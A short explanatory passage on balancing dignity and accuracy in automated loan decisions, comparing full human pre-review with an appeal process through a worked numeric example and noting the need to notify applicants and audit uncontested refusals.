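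Dignity can also conflict with accuracy. If human reviewers make a loan system's decisions worse, more applicants will be wrongly refused, and a sympathetic conversation won't replace the loan they needed. One compromise is to let the system decide and give everyone an easy way to appeal to a person with the authority to change the decision.

For example, a system might make 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong refusals. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 40% of the wrong refusals corrects 8. If nobody checks in advance, 60 applicants might appeal, including 10 of the 20 whom the system wrongly refused. A reviewer who hears all 60 appeals and recognises 80% of the wrong refusals among them also corrects 8. With 60 cases instead of 1,000, she can spend far longer on each one. Each applicant can also explain what the system didn't know.

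This arrangement does not help the other 10 wrongly refused applicants. They may not know that they can appeal, or may lack the time or confidence. The organisation would have to tell people clearly that an automated system refused them, and check a sample of the refusals that nobody contested.
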